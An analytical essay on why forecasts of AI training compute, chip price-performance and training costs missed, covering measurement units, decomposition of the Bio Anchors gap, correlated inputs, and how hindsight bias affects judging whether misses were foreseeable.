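One way to account for differences in precision is to multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits or 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a score of 4,992. The US Commerce Department used this measure, which it calls total processing performance, in its October 2023 export rule. Chips that scored 4,800 or more needed a license for export to China, so the A100 was just over the limit.

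Epoch AI also uses this measure for its price-performance trend of 49% a year. The trend's 90% interval is 36% to 66%, so Cotra's assumed rate of 32% is just below it. The weighting prevents most, but not all, format changes from looking like progress. Nvidia's GB300 performs 4-bit operations three times as fast as 8-bit ones, so its score is 50% higher at 4 bits than at 8.

Epoch AI seems to have used the 4-bit score. In its data, the GB300 offers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200, although the two have about the same 8-bit speed. Using the 8-bit score would lower average price-performance at the end of 2025 by about 18%.

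Weighting can also hide real gains. If a model learns as well from 8-bit arithmetic as from 16-bit, a developer who switches gets twice as much training for the same money, but the weighted measure doesn't change. A modeler estimating what a developer can afford should count operations in the format the developer will use, but someone comparing chips across a decade needs the weighted measure, or at least a fixed format.

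Analysts also convert chips into H100-equivalents. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, about 800,000 of the AI chips that Broadcom supplies to Google count as 2 million H100s, or 2.5 each. Shipments rose about 65% in one quarter while their computing power doubled, so the average chip became about 20% more powerful, which a simple count of chips would not show. But the conversion depends on the number format. A B200 is worth 2.3 H100s if both use 8-bit numbers, and 4.5 if the B200 uses 4-bit numbers while the H100 uses 8-bit ones.

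### When arithmetic is not the limit

Operations per second are a poor guide to how many users a chip can serve. A chip has to read the model's parameters from memory to write each token. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 gigabytes in 8-bit form. SemiAnalysis lists the H100's memory at 80 gigabytes, with a bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, so the chip can read the whole model about 48 times a second. Writing 48 tokens a second for one user takes about 7 trillion operations a second, or 0.3% of the H100's 8-bit peak.

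Serving many users at once makes better use of the chip, because it can read the parameters once to produce a token for each user. But the chip also has to store every user's conversation. With this model loaded, the H100 has 10 gigabytes left for conversations, while the B200 has 110 of its 180 gigabytes left. The B200 has eleven times as much space for conversations, but only 2.3 times the 8-bit speed.

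For years, counting operations overstated how well chips performed at inference. Longterm Wiki reproduces hardware trends showing that computing performance doubled every 2.3 years, while memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four. For the latest systems, counting operations understates performance instead. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, November 2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips.

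According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index rates a GB300 at about 25 H100s for the agentic work it models, though the GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times higher. Connecting chips in groups of 72 instead of eight nearly doubles each chip's capacity, even with the same silicon. Li (2026) found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total capacity for such work grew 4.6× in a year, while computing power grew 2.6×.

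A score like this depends on the intended workload. Nexithon Technologies cites a test in which an Nvidia system generated 161 tokens a second for each of five simultaneous users. With 1,536 users, the same type of system produced 61 times as many tokens in total, but only 32 a second for each user.

The earlier misses would still be misses under the index, because those forecasts were about training or chip prices. One XPT team anticipated the problem, suggesting that raw speed might stop rising while memory designs kept improving, and that an "effective FLOP rate" might replace the usual measure.

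### Longer training runs

The training time of leading language models has grown 1.4× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

This matters for forecasts of cost because a run that occupies the same chips for longer uses up more of their value. Suppose OpenAI had bought no more chips after GPT-4 but had made its training runs 1.4× longer each year. If each day of training cost the same, a run that cost $40 million in March 2023 would have cost $72 million by the end of 2024. The increase in length alone would have taken the cost past $70 million, the top of the superforecasters' range.

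Run length can't grow indefinitely, because a developer who starts early is stuck with older chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be finished by a certain date, and chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of L years must start L years before the deadline, so its result is proportional to:

L × e^(−gL)

The best length for a training run is 1/g years, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and price-performance. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3× a year and price-performance 1.35×, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On current trends, training runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

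The limit on run length depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, the same formula gives 4.6 months. Developers can loosen the limit somewhat by adding new chips partway through a run, which Epoch AI thinks is possible with enough engineering work. If run length stopped growing and the other two factors in Epoch AI's earlier breakdown kept growing as before, training compute would grow about 2.4× a year.

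One XPT team noted a general view that experiments lasting more than a few months were unwise, and wondered whether this would limit spending on any single experiment. The limit was real, but developers hadn't reached it, leaving room for several years of growth.

### Where a training run ends

When Cotra wrote, training a language model mostly meant one long stage of predicting text, called pre-training. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, and the size of that second stage varies widely. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training at $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million chip-hours at $2 each. It later spent about $294,000 on the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into the reasoning model R1, which added 5% to that cost. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning used about as much compute as pre-training.

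So a question about the largest training run could have two answers for Grok 4 that differ by a factor of two. Models that share a base are even harder to count. If OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o, one could count the original pre-training toward each of them, toward GPT-4o alone, or toward a single training run that lasted more than a year. One XPT team expected something like this by 2050. The team thought developers might by then improve long-lived models bit by bit, and that it might no longer be "coherent to talk about a single AI experiment".

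Final runs are also only a small part of research spending. DeepSeek said its $5.6 million figure excluded earlier research and experiments. OpenAI's research compute in 2025 cost about 20 times as much as the largest known run. Cotra had guessed in 2020 that the full cost of a large project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would be 2 to 10 times the compute cost of its final run. That range isn't directly comparable to OpenAI's ratio, because OpenAI was developing many models in 2025.

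Research spending can also grow at a different rate from the cost of the largest run. Epoch AI finds that total compute spending, which includes serving models as well as research, is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI, while the record cost of a single run has grown about 2× a year since GPT-4. Using these totals to judge the Direct Approach range for spending growth would show a far larger miss than using single-run costs.

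### Which misses are partly changes of unit

| Forecast | Effect of the unit | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2024 (XPT) | Up to 30-fold, depending on number format | Unsettled without an agreed format |
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 (Cotra, 2020) | Twofold, if developers train in 8 bits | Too low in either format |
| Yearly gain in FLOP per dollar (Cotra) | Observed gain is 35% or 49%, depending on the measure | About right, or slightly low |
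| Fastest supercomputer in 2025 (Metaculus professionals) | Ninefold, between 64-bit and mixed precision | Too high at 64 bits, too low in mixed precision |
| Compute of the largest run in 2025 (Metaculus professionals) | About fourfold at most | Too low |
| Cost of the largest run by end of 2024 (XPT) | Twofold, from the costing method | Too low |

Units matter most for price-performance. Epoch AI's calculation of run length uses a yearly gain of 35%, with an interval of 25% to 47% that contains Cotra's 32%. Epoch AI's weighted measure gives 49%, which is 14 percentage points above the 35% figure, whereas Cotra's rate is only 3 points below it.

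Differences in how compute is counted are too small to explain the whole error in the forecasts of training compute. If half of Grok 4's compute went to reinforcement learning, excluding it reduces the professionals' error from a factor of 17 to a factor of about 9. If xAI also trained entirely in 8-bit precision, and would have performed half as many operations in 16-bit precision, the error is still a factor of about 4.

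The XPT's forecast of training cost is in dollars, so number formats don't affect it directly. Reinforcement learning can't explain the miss either, because it was still a small part of training costs in 2024. Bringing Metaculus's $178 million down to the $70 million limit would require excluding 60% of the cost. The other plausible changes to the definition, such as adding earlier experiments or staff, would make the miss larger.

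## How the causes combine in a single miss

Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors model gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes the difference mainly to one input, the rate of algorithmic progress. But Bio Anchors multiplies its inputs, so several modest errors in the same direction could also have produced a date that late.

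### Dividing the gap

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's yearly growth factors with figures that John Crox took from Epoch AI in 2025 to update Davidson's takeoff model. The table adds the size of each gap and its share of the total.

| Input | Cotra | Epoch AI data | Ratio | Log of ratio (base 10) | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.21 | 0.084 | 13% |
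| Price of computation | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.08 | 0.032 | 5% |
| Length of training run | Not modeled | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.176 | 27% |
| Algorithms | 1.3 | 3.0 | 2.31 | 0.363 | 55% |
| Effective compute | 2.4 | 10.7 | 4.5 | 0.656 | 100% |

The ratios multiply to 4.5, so each input's share of the gap is the logarithm of its ratio divided by the logarithm of 4.5. An input that Cotra didn't model counts as a factor of 1. On these figures, algorithms account for slightly more than half of the gap. Cotra's estimate for algorithms was low mostly because it was based on image classifiers.

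### Checking the figures

The first three numbers in the Epoch AI column match Epoch AI's growth rates for the number of chips in a training run, the speed of each chip and the length of the run, based on 63 frontier models, so they don't measure quite what their labels suggest. The number of chips is a fair stand-in for spending only if the price of a chip stays the same. If that price rose 10% a year, spending on chips would grow 1.9× a year and computation per dollar only 1.3×, the rate Cotra assumed.

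The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, but a direct estimate of their product for the same group of models is 4.2×. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data, since it doesn't know all three quantities for every model. At 4.2×, effective compute grows 12.5× a year, and the four inputs leave about 9% of the larger gap unexplained.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* makes a more serious error in its text. It says that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6× better every year, but Cotra's inputs multiply to about 2.4×. The 3.6× is Epoch AI's figure for growth in training compute before any algorithmic gain. Comparing it with 10.7× leaves a gap of 3.0×, which equals the rate of algorithmic progress, so algorithms seem to explain the whole gap. Comparing Cotra's 2.4× with 10.7× gives the actual gap of 4.5×.

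The table also compares different periods, since Cotra's growth rates apply from 2025 onward and Epoch AI's data start in 2018. For the years up to 2025, Cotra expected spending to double about every six months, or grow 4× a year, which was faster than it actually grew. If we use that rate and count longer training runs as spending, the overestimate of spending partly offsets the other errors. Algorithms then account for 182% of the gap, price for 16% and spending for minus 98%, percentages that are hard to interpret as shares of blame.

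Cotra expected developers to spend more than they did and to get less computation for each dollar. These errors offset each other, so Cotra's forecast of training compute was much more accurate than the forecasts behind it. A $1 billion run in 2025 at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar would use 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. Correcting only the price, using Cotra's 2022 figure of 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, would have made the forecast more than seven times too high.

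### What counts as spending

Cotra's spending input was the cost of computation for one training run, so it already included the effect of longer runs. Counting longer runs as spending raises its observed growth to 1.7 × 1.5, or 2.55× a year, close to Cottier and colleagues' estimate of 2.4×. On this count, spending accounts for 40% of the gap.

The split also depends on which observations one uses. In the table below, run length is a separate input only in the first and last rows.

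| Observed growth rates | Spending | Price | Run length | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As compiled | 13% | 5% | 27% | 55% |
| Run length counted as spending (2.55×) | 40% | 5% | – | 55% |
| Epoch AI's dashboard: cost 3.5×, price-performance 1.49× | 49% | 7% | – | 44% |
| Record cost since GPT-4 from Poleg (2.0×), dashboard price-performance | 27% | 10% | – | 63% |
| As compiled, but algorithms at Ho's best guess of 10× | 7% | 3% | 15% | 75% |

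The second row represents Bio Anchors more faithfully than the first because it uses Cotra's own definition of spending. According to the dashboard figures, spending was the largest cause of the miss.

Spending's share varies most, from 7% to 49%, partly because two of the rows count run length separately. The share for algorithms ranges from 44% to 75%, but this range understates the uncertainty. If algorithms improved by only 1.8× a year, the bottom of Ho and colleagues' 95% interval, they would account for 33% of the gap as originally compiled. The price of computation mattered least in all of these calculations.

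### From growth rates to dates

An input's share of the gap in growth isn't the same as its share of the delay. Suppose effective compute had to rise by twelve orders of magnitude from 2020, the increase *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses, and grew at a constant rate.

| Inputs corrected to the Epoch AI figures | Growth per year | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4× | 32 | 2052 |
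| Algorithms only | 5.5× | 16 | 2036 |
| Everything except algorithms | 4.6× | 18 | 2038 |
| All | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting algorithms first moves the forecast date 16 years earlier, but correcting them last moves it only 6, because growth is already faster and fewer years remain to be removed. Algorithms therefore account for 6 to 16 of the 20 years, depending on the order of the corrections. The average of the two orders is 11 years, but a modeler can't use that average to predict how far the date will move when they fix one input.

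The 2052 in the first row is close to Cotra's real median partly by luck. Bio Anchors projected faster growth before 2025 and slower growth later, as its inputs approached their limits.

Those limits matter for the claim in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone "would have gotten it very close". Cotra gave the most weight, 30%, to a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting about 17 minutes to 12 days. The median requirement for that network was 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and Cotra assumed better algorithms could reduce it by at most a factor of about 1,000, to 3 × 10³¹.

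Algorithms reach that limit in about 2040 at Cotra's halving time of two years, and in 2026 at 3× a year. Both dates come before the mid-2040s, when Cotra's projections for spending and prices first make 3 × 10³¹ FLOP affordable. In this comparison, raising the rate without raising the limit would therefore hardly have changed the median date. This calculation is rough because Cotra's curves level off gradually, but it suggests that the limit on algorithmic progress was as important an error as the rate.

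### The 2025 rerun of the takeoff model

Crox tested new inputs in Davidson's model, where growth can speed up as AI takes over more work. The relevant date is when AI could do all the work people were paid to do in 2020.

| Changes to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation | 2032 |
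| Both | Late 2028 |

The first change raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5× a year to about 12×. The second lowered the estimated effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². Crox guessed that the best systems of late 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research and development tasks, and estimated that they represented about 10²⁷ FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1% automation to 100% takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute, and Crox reached the lower figure by starting from 2.5%.

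Faster growth moved the date by about five years when Crox changed it alone, but by only about three when it was added after the new automation estimate. The two changes together moved the date by about eleven years, so faster growth accounts for either nearly half of the change or a little over a quarter. Crox's own summary puts its share at about half, which is correct only if growth is changed first.

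*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but with those numbers alone it gives late 2034. The 2030 figure averages scenarios that also include the new automation estimate and, in most cases, a slowdown in growth after 2025. Crox's central scenario reached full automation in 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one in 2026, and the conservative one in 2035.

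Correcting early growth from 2.5× to 12× a year saved only five years in Davidson's model. If growth stayed at those rates, covering the nine orders of magnitude from 10²⁷ to 10³⁶ FLOP would take about 23 years at 2.5× and 8 years at 12×. The correction probably made less difference in the model because investment rises and AI begins to speed up research well before full automation, so the slow early growth in the original version would have ended anyway.

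The estimate of current automation is also much harder to check than a growth rate. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible. So the rerun is good evidence that Davidson's growth inputs were too low, but weaker evidence for any particular date.

### Inputs that rise together

A single event can raise several inputs at once. After a product like ChatGPT succeeds, investors pay for more chips, chipmakers can afford to design faster ones, and AI companies hire more researchers and give them more computation for experiments. A collapse in investment would have the opposite effect on all three. A Monte Carlo model that draws each input independently will rarely produce a future in which the inputs are all high or all low.

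Suppose a forecast multiplies three inputs, and the logarithm of each has standard deviation σ. If every pair has correlation ρ, then:

variance of the log of the product = 3σ² + 6ρσ²

The first term is the sum of the three variances, and the second comes from the three pairs. The product's standard deviation is √3σ (1.73σ) if the inputs are independent and √6σ (2.45σ) if they have a correlation of 0.5. A model that ignores this correlation gives a range 71% as wide as it should be on a logarithmic scale, so its 80% range will contain the outcome about 64% of the time.

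For example, suppose each input has an 80% range that extends a factor of 1.5 above and below its median.

| Percentile of the product, as a multiple of its median | Independent inputs | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90th | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 99th | 3.6 | 6.1 |

Cost estimators have the same problem when they add up the parts of a large project. Henke (2024), in *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation*, warns that leaving out correlation causes significant errors, which generally grow with distance from the median. In the example, both columns have the same median, so a modeler who checks only the central forecast won't notice the error.

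Correlation also makes several misses together less surprising. If each of the three inputs has a 10% chance of exceeding its range, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance that all three do from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 64.

A modeler can add correlation between inputs without changing their ranges. The Iman–Conover method, which Henke reviews, reorders the values already drawn for each input so that high values tend to appear together. The modeler still has to choose the correlation, and AI's short history contains too few separate booms and slumps to measure it well.

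Some pairs of inputs may move in opposite directions. A surge in demand for chips can raise their price, so high spending would buy less computation per dollar. Faster algorithmic progress also makes long training runs less worthwhile. These effects would narrow the total range, though probably not enough to cancel the effect of a general boom or slump in investment.

### When one cause produces another

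An error is hard to divide among its causes when one input changes because another did. Correlation between inputs makes ranges too narrow, but it doesn't create this problem by itself. Suppose an unexpectedly good algorithm doubles what each unit of compute can do, and investors respond by doubling their spending. Effective compute is then four times the forecast. Without the algorithm, the whole error disappears, because investors would have had nothing to respond to, while without their response, half of it disappears on a logarithmic scale. These percentages add up to 150%, so they can't be shares of a single total.

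The measured rate of algorithmic progress probably includes some of this overlap, because some algorithms work better at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the Transformer's advantage over the older LSTM was about 77-fold at 2017 compute levels and 352-fold at 2023 levels. The two estimates may not use exactly the same version of the Transformer, but much of the increase would come from running a known design with more compute. By contrast, the choice between two common training methods, Adam and SGD, made about the same proportional difference at every scale the researchers tested.

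We can use their results to illustrate how much of the gap might shift from algorithms to compute. In the original comparison, training compute grew 3.6× a year instead of the 1.8× implied by Cotra's inputs. If the Transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, that extra growth would raise measured algorithmic efficiency by about 26% a year with no new ideas. If we attribute this part to compute, algorithms' share of the gap falls from 55% to 40%. The 40% is only an illustration because it depends on extending trends from very small models.

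Davidson's model calculates algorithmic progress from growth in research labor and computation, rather than taking it as a direct input. To get progress of 3× a year, Crox had to make these research inputs grow 2.4× a year, because the model assumes that each doubling of them yields 1.25 doublings of efficiency. An error about algorithmic progress is therefore an error about how much companies would put into research, and that amount depends partly on the same investors who pay for training runs.

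The miss in the XPT forecast of training cost is hard to divide among its causes even without such links. The superforecasters' median of $35 million was 3.5 times the $10 million that some participants took as the current cost. But OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by then, at an estimated cost of $40 million, so that starting point was too low by a factor of four. If Metaculus's $178 million uses rental prices, the costing method adds another factor of about two. Together these would make the forecast too low by a factor of eight, but it was too low by a factor of only five.

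The difference comes from an error in the other direction. By Cottier and colleagues' preferred method, the record cost would have risen from $40 million to about $89 million by the end of 2024, a factor of 2.2, whereas the superforecasters had allowed for a factor of 3.5. They may therefore have overestimated the cost's growth and underestimated its starting level. If the $178 million isn't based on rental prices, though, the cost grew 4.5-fold from GPT-4, and they underestimated both the growth and the starting level.

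## Judging after the fact whether a miss was foreseeable

OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 when the XPT closed, but outsiders didn't know this, so the superforecasters couldn't have used its cost as a starting point. They might have been able to avoid other errors, but it is hard to say which. Anyone judging the forecasts in 2026 knows how much companies went on to spend, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was (hindsight bias).

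### Experiments on hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Participants read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as Britain's war with the Gurkas of Nepal in 1814, and gave a probability for each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description, while four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true. Participants who read no outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, compared with 57% among those who read that Britain had won.

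In two further experiments, Fischhoff asked participants to set the outcome aside.

| What participants estimated | Cases in which the reported outcome seemed likelier | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| How likely each outcome was | 24 of 24 | 10.8 points |
| What they would have said without knowing the outcome | 13 of 16 | 9.2 points |
| What other students, who didn't know the outcome, had said | 14 of 16 | 8.7 points |

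Trying to ignore the outcome made little difference. In the first experiment, reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds that students gave it. If a reviewer now thinks a sensible forecaster in 2022 would have given very high spending a 40% chance, halving the odds to correct for this effect lowers that to 25%. The correction is crude because it is based on students reading about obscure events.

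The outcome also changed which facts seemed important. On a seven-point scale of relevance, participants rated the sentence that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" 5.8 if they had read of a British victory and 4.1 if they had read of a Gurka one. Someone who rereads the forecasting debates of 2020 will likewise notice the remarks that fit what happened. In *Hindsight bias*, Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter on the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." By his account, she showed how people blamed the Navy's commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise.

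Later research suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't know it. An earlier meta-analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), found a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

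Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants, according to *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, part of FORRT's catalog of replications. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. FORRT lists another failed replication, but its description is so similar to that of Seda's study that the two may share data.

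After an event happens, it is reasonable to raise the estimate of how likely it was, up to a point. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red and two blue, replacing the ball each time, so the chance of blue on the next draw seems to be 50%. If the fifth ball is blue, a better estimate of what that chance had been is above 50% (57% if every mix was equally likely at the start). A miss is therefore some evidence that forecasters underestimated the risk, but a single miss should change the estimate only a little.

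### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect on it, according to Fischhoff's review *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025). Expertise may not help either. The 1991 meta-analysis found less bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 one, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation between expertise and bias.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, recommend asking people to explain how a different outcome could have happened. In one experiment they describe, physicians learned a patient's symptoms and then the correct diagnosis. Those who first had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis showed less bias, though still some. Two or three alternatives work best, because when people struggle to think of ten, they conclude that the real outcome was inevitable.

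Guilbault and colleagues found as much hindsight bias in studies that tried to reduce it as in other studies. Their average covers many methods, so this one may still work, but Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, also report that a sizable reduction usually takes great effort. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) reports a more hopeful result. Participants who were told to judge in hindsight and then in foresight lowered their probabilities again after the second instruction.

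Before judging a forecast of training costs, a reviewer should write down two or three ways costs could have stayed low, such as the public ignoring chatbots or a recession cutting technology budgets. The reviewer should then search as thoroughly for arguments that these things would happen as for warnings of high spending. If the arguments on both sides were equally good at the time, the warnings were not a clear signal.

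People's memories of what they expected are poor evidence. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth asked students how likely various events were. For the events they thought had happened, the students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had. Motives can also distort what people say. Roese and Vohs report that people who felt in control of something that went badly tend to say they couldn't have seen it coming, while bystanders say they knew it would happen. Modelers may therefore be too quick to excuse themselves, and critics too quick to blame them. A reviewer should rely on texts written before the outcome.

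### How forecasters defend their misses

The political psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts on world politics react when their predictions fail. Two common defenses, described in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), are that the expected outcome almost happened and that it will still happen. CXO Advisory's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book lists bad luck as another. Any of these can be true, so a reviewer needs to check them.

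If a forecast has dates, the easiest defense to check is that it was wrong only about timing. On the superforecasters' median path, the cost of the largest training run doesn't reach Metaculus's $178 million until about 2044. A 20-year error is too large to excuse as a matter of timing, especially when the question was about a particular year.

A claim that a forecast was almost right is hard to test. A forecaster might say that spending would have stayed low if ChatGPT had failed, but nobody can rerun 2022 to check. Forecasters who use this defense should also say which of their successful forecasts almost failed.

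Bad luck is a plausible explanation for one miss, but much less so for many. Friedman (2025) points out in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that one lost battle can't show that a general who expected to win had poor judgment, but a record of many such predictions can.

### When a dissenter turns out to be right

After a surprise, people often point to someone who predicted it as proof that others could have done the same. Suppose twenty people independently disagree with the consensus, and each has a 5% chance of being right. The chance that at least one of them is right is:

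1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Among twenty dissenters, someone will probably look prescient even if none has any special insight. If one does have insight, and a 50% chance of being right, the chance that at least one dissenter is right rises only to 81%. The chance that exactly one is right is 38% in both cases, so finding one correct dissenter among the twenty is no evidence that the group contained an insightful one. In a class on forecasting published by Edge (2015), Tetlock said of one such success, "It was statistically inevitable that someone was going to win, and someone won."

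A reviewer therefore needs to know how many people dissented and in which direction. If ten expected much faster growth and ten expected a collapse, almost any large surprise will prove somebody right. A modeler who read all twenty would have had reason to widen the range but not to move its center.

The dissenters' reasons matter as well. Twenty people who repeat the same argument will be right or wrong together, so they count as one dissenter, and the chance that any of them is right is 5% instead of 64%. A correct prediction made for a wrong reason is also poor evidence of insight. For example, someone who expected spending to soar because governments would build AI for their armies did not foresee a consumer chatbot.

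The reviewer should also check the dissenter's other forecasts, but a short record of bold predictions proves little. Someone with no insight who makes ten predictions, each with a 5% chance of coming true, has a 9% chance of getting two or more right. Among twenty such people, the chance that at least one will do so is 83%. Vague predictions can't be scored. *Forecasting Tournaments* notes that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, depending on context.

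### Grading what was known

Roese and Vohs point out that courts in many countries judge defendants only by what they could reasonably have known when they acted. A fair standard for forecasters is similar, but "could have known" covers very different situations, which we can distinguish by grading the written record.

| Grade | What the record contained before the forecast | Fair criticism of the modeler |
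|---|---|---|
| Flagged | The modeler's own text identified the risk | Knew of the problem but didn't carry it into the numbers |
| Argued | Someone had published a reasoned argument with data | Should have found the argument and answered it |
| Conceivable | People had mentioned the possibility, but nobody had given it a probability | Should have allowed for surprises of this general kind |
| Absent | Nothing pointed to it | None for failing to name it |

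A passage in a forecast counts as flagging a risk only if it is about the input that missed. A disclaimer that all the numbers in a model are uncertain shouldn't count, because almost every forecast has one. A statement that a particular number rests on little research should count, even if it doesn't say whether the number is too high or too low. A remark that spending "could explode" belongs under "conceivable" unless the writer supported it with figures.

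A miss was foreseeable only if the forecaster could have had the relevant information at the time. A modeler in 2020 couldn't have used a warning published in 2022, but someone who reused that model's numbers in 2023 could have. GPT-4's cost was still private in October 2022, so outsiders can't be faulted for not knowing it then.

### Could the modeler have used the warning?

A warning may be correct but impractical to act on. Someone who objected in 2020 that progress in image classification was a poor guide to progress in language models may have been right, but a modeler might have had to collect results from hundreds of models, or train new ones, to estimate the rate for language models more accurately. Criticizing the modeler for not acting on the warning is fair only if the data existed and the modeler had time to use them.

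Other responses take only minutes, such as replacing a single number with a range, or doubling and halving each input to see how far the final date moves. The doubling and halving test requires no knowledge of the future, and it shows the modeler which inputs deserve more research. A modeler who skipped it and then spent months on an input that hardly affects the result is open to criticism, even if better research on the important inputs would have been difficult.

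A modeler who can't resolve an objection can still give it some weight. If there is a one-in-four chance that the critic's growth rate is right, the modeler can use that rate in a quarter of the simulation's runs.

### Foreseeing an event and allowing for it

A forecaster could have included high spending in a range without predicting ChatGPT, by estimating how often similar trends had broken in the past and allowing for another break, whatever its cause.

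Suppose a spending forecast follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The forecaster then adds a 20% chance that an unknown event disrupts the trend and triples the standard deviation.

| | No allowance for a break | 20% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| 90% range around the median | 3 times lower to 3 times higher | 5 times lower to 5 times higher |
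| Chance that spending exceeds ten times the median | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 37 |

The range widens moderately, but an extreme outcome becomes about 60 times more likely. The median doesn't change, because the forecaster doesn't know which way the surprise will go. A forecaster who could name the event might have moved the median too.

A miss should therefore be judged both on whether the event was foreseeable and on whether the range was wide enough. Even if nobody could have named the event beforehand, and it is graded "absent", the range may still have been too narrow for a field where large surprises had been common. Fischhoff quotes Wohlstetter's lesson from Pearl Harbor, that we must "accept the fact of uncertainty and learn to live with it."

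To judge more fairly whether a range should have been wider, a reviewer can apply the same widening rule to all of the forecaster's ranges, including those that held. If the 90% ranges then contain the outcome nearly every time, the rule makes them too wide. Looking only at the miss is less fair because it is easy to name a range afterward that would have contained the outcome. A range from $1 million to $100 billion would have contained the cost of the largest training run, but it would have been useless for planning a budget.

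### Problems with the written record

Public writing is an incomplete record of what people expected. Engineers at AI companies and investors who expected spending to soar had good reasons to keep quiet, so a grade of "absent" can't show that nobody saw the surprise coming. This matters less when judging a modeler, who couldn't have read private opinions. Prolific writers can make a surprise look more foreseeable than it was, because someone who has published hundreds of posts may have mentioned nearly every possibility.

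Correct warnings are also easier to find afterward, because people cite and repost them and soon forget the wrong ones. A search in 2026 will therefore undercount the dissenters who were wrong, which makes the correct ones look more impressive than they should. Forecasting tournaments and surveys are better evidence because they keep everyone's answers. The XPT also kept the teams' written reasons.

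The more serious objection is that the grader knows the outcome. A grader who knows that spending soared may read a casual remark as a reasoned argument and grade it "argued" instead of "conceivable". Roese and Vohs report that hindsight bias is stronger when the outcome has a simple causal explanation, and the explanation here is very simple, that ChatGPT attracted users and then money, which was spent on chips. The bias may therefore be larger here than in experiments where participants read a single sentence about the outcome.

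A grader can limit the problem by writing down the criteria before searching, or by testing the passages on other people. Fischhoff chose obscure events so that participants wouldn't know what had really happened. For the same reason, a grader could remove the names and dates from a set of old passages, including the wrong predictions, and ask readers which way the input went. If they do no better than chance, the passages gave little warning. But many readers would still recognize a debate about AI spending.

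A miss can still look foreseeable after a reviewer allows for hindsight bias. The largest effect in Fischhoff's first experiment multiplied the judged odds of an outcome by 3.5, which would turn a 5% chance into about 16%. If a reviewer finds several well-supported warnings from before the forecast and few good arguments on the other side, a bias of that size probably doesn't fully explain why the miss looks foreseeable.

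## What was said before the misses, cause by cause

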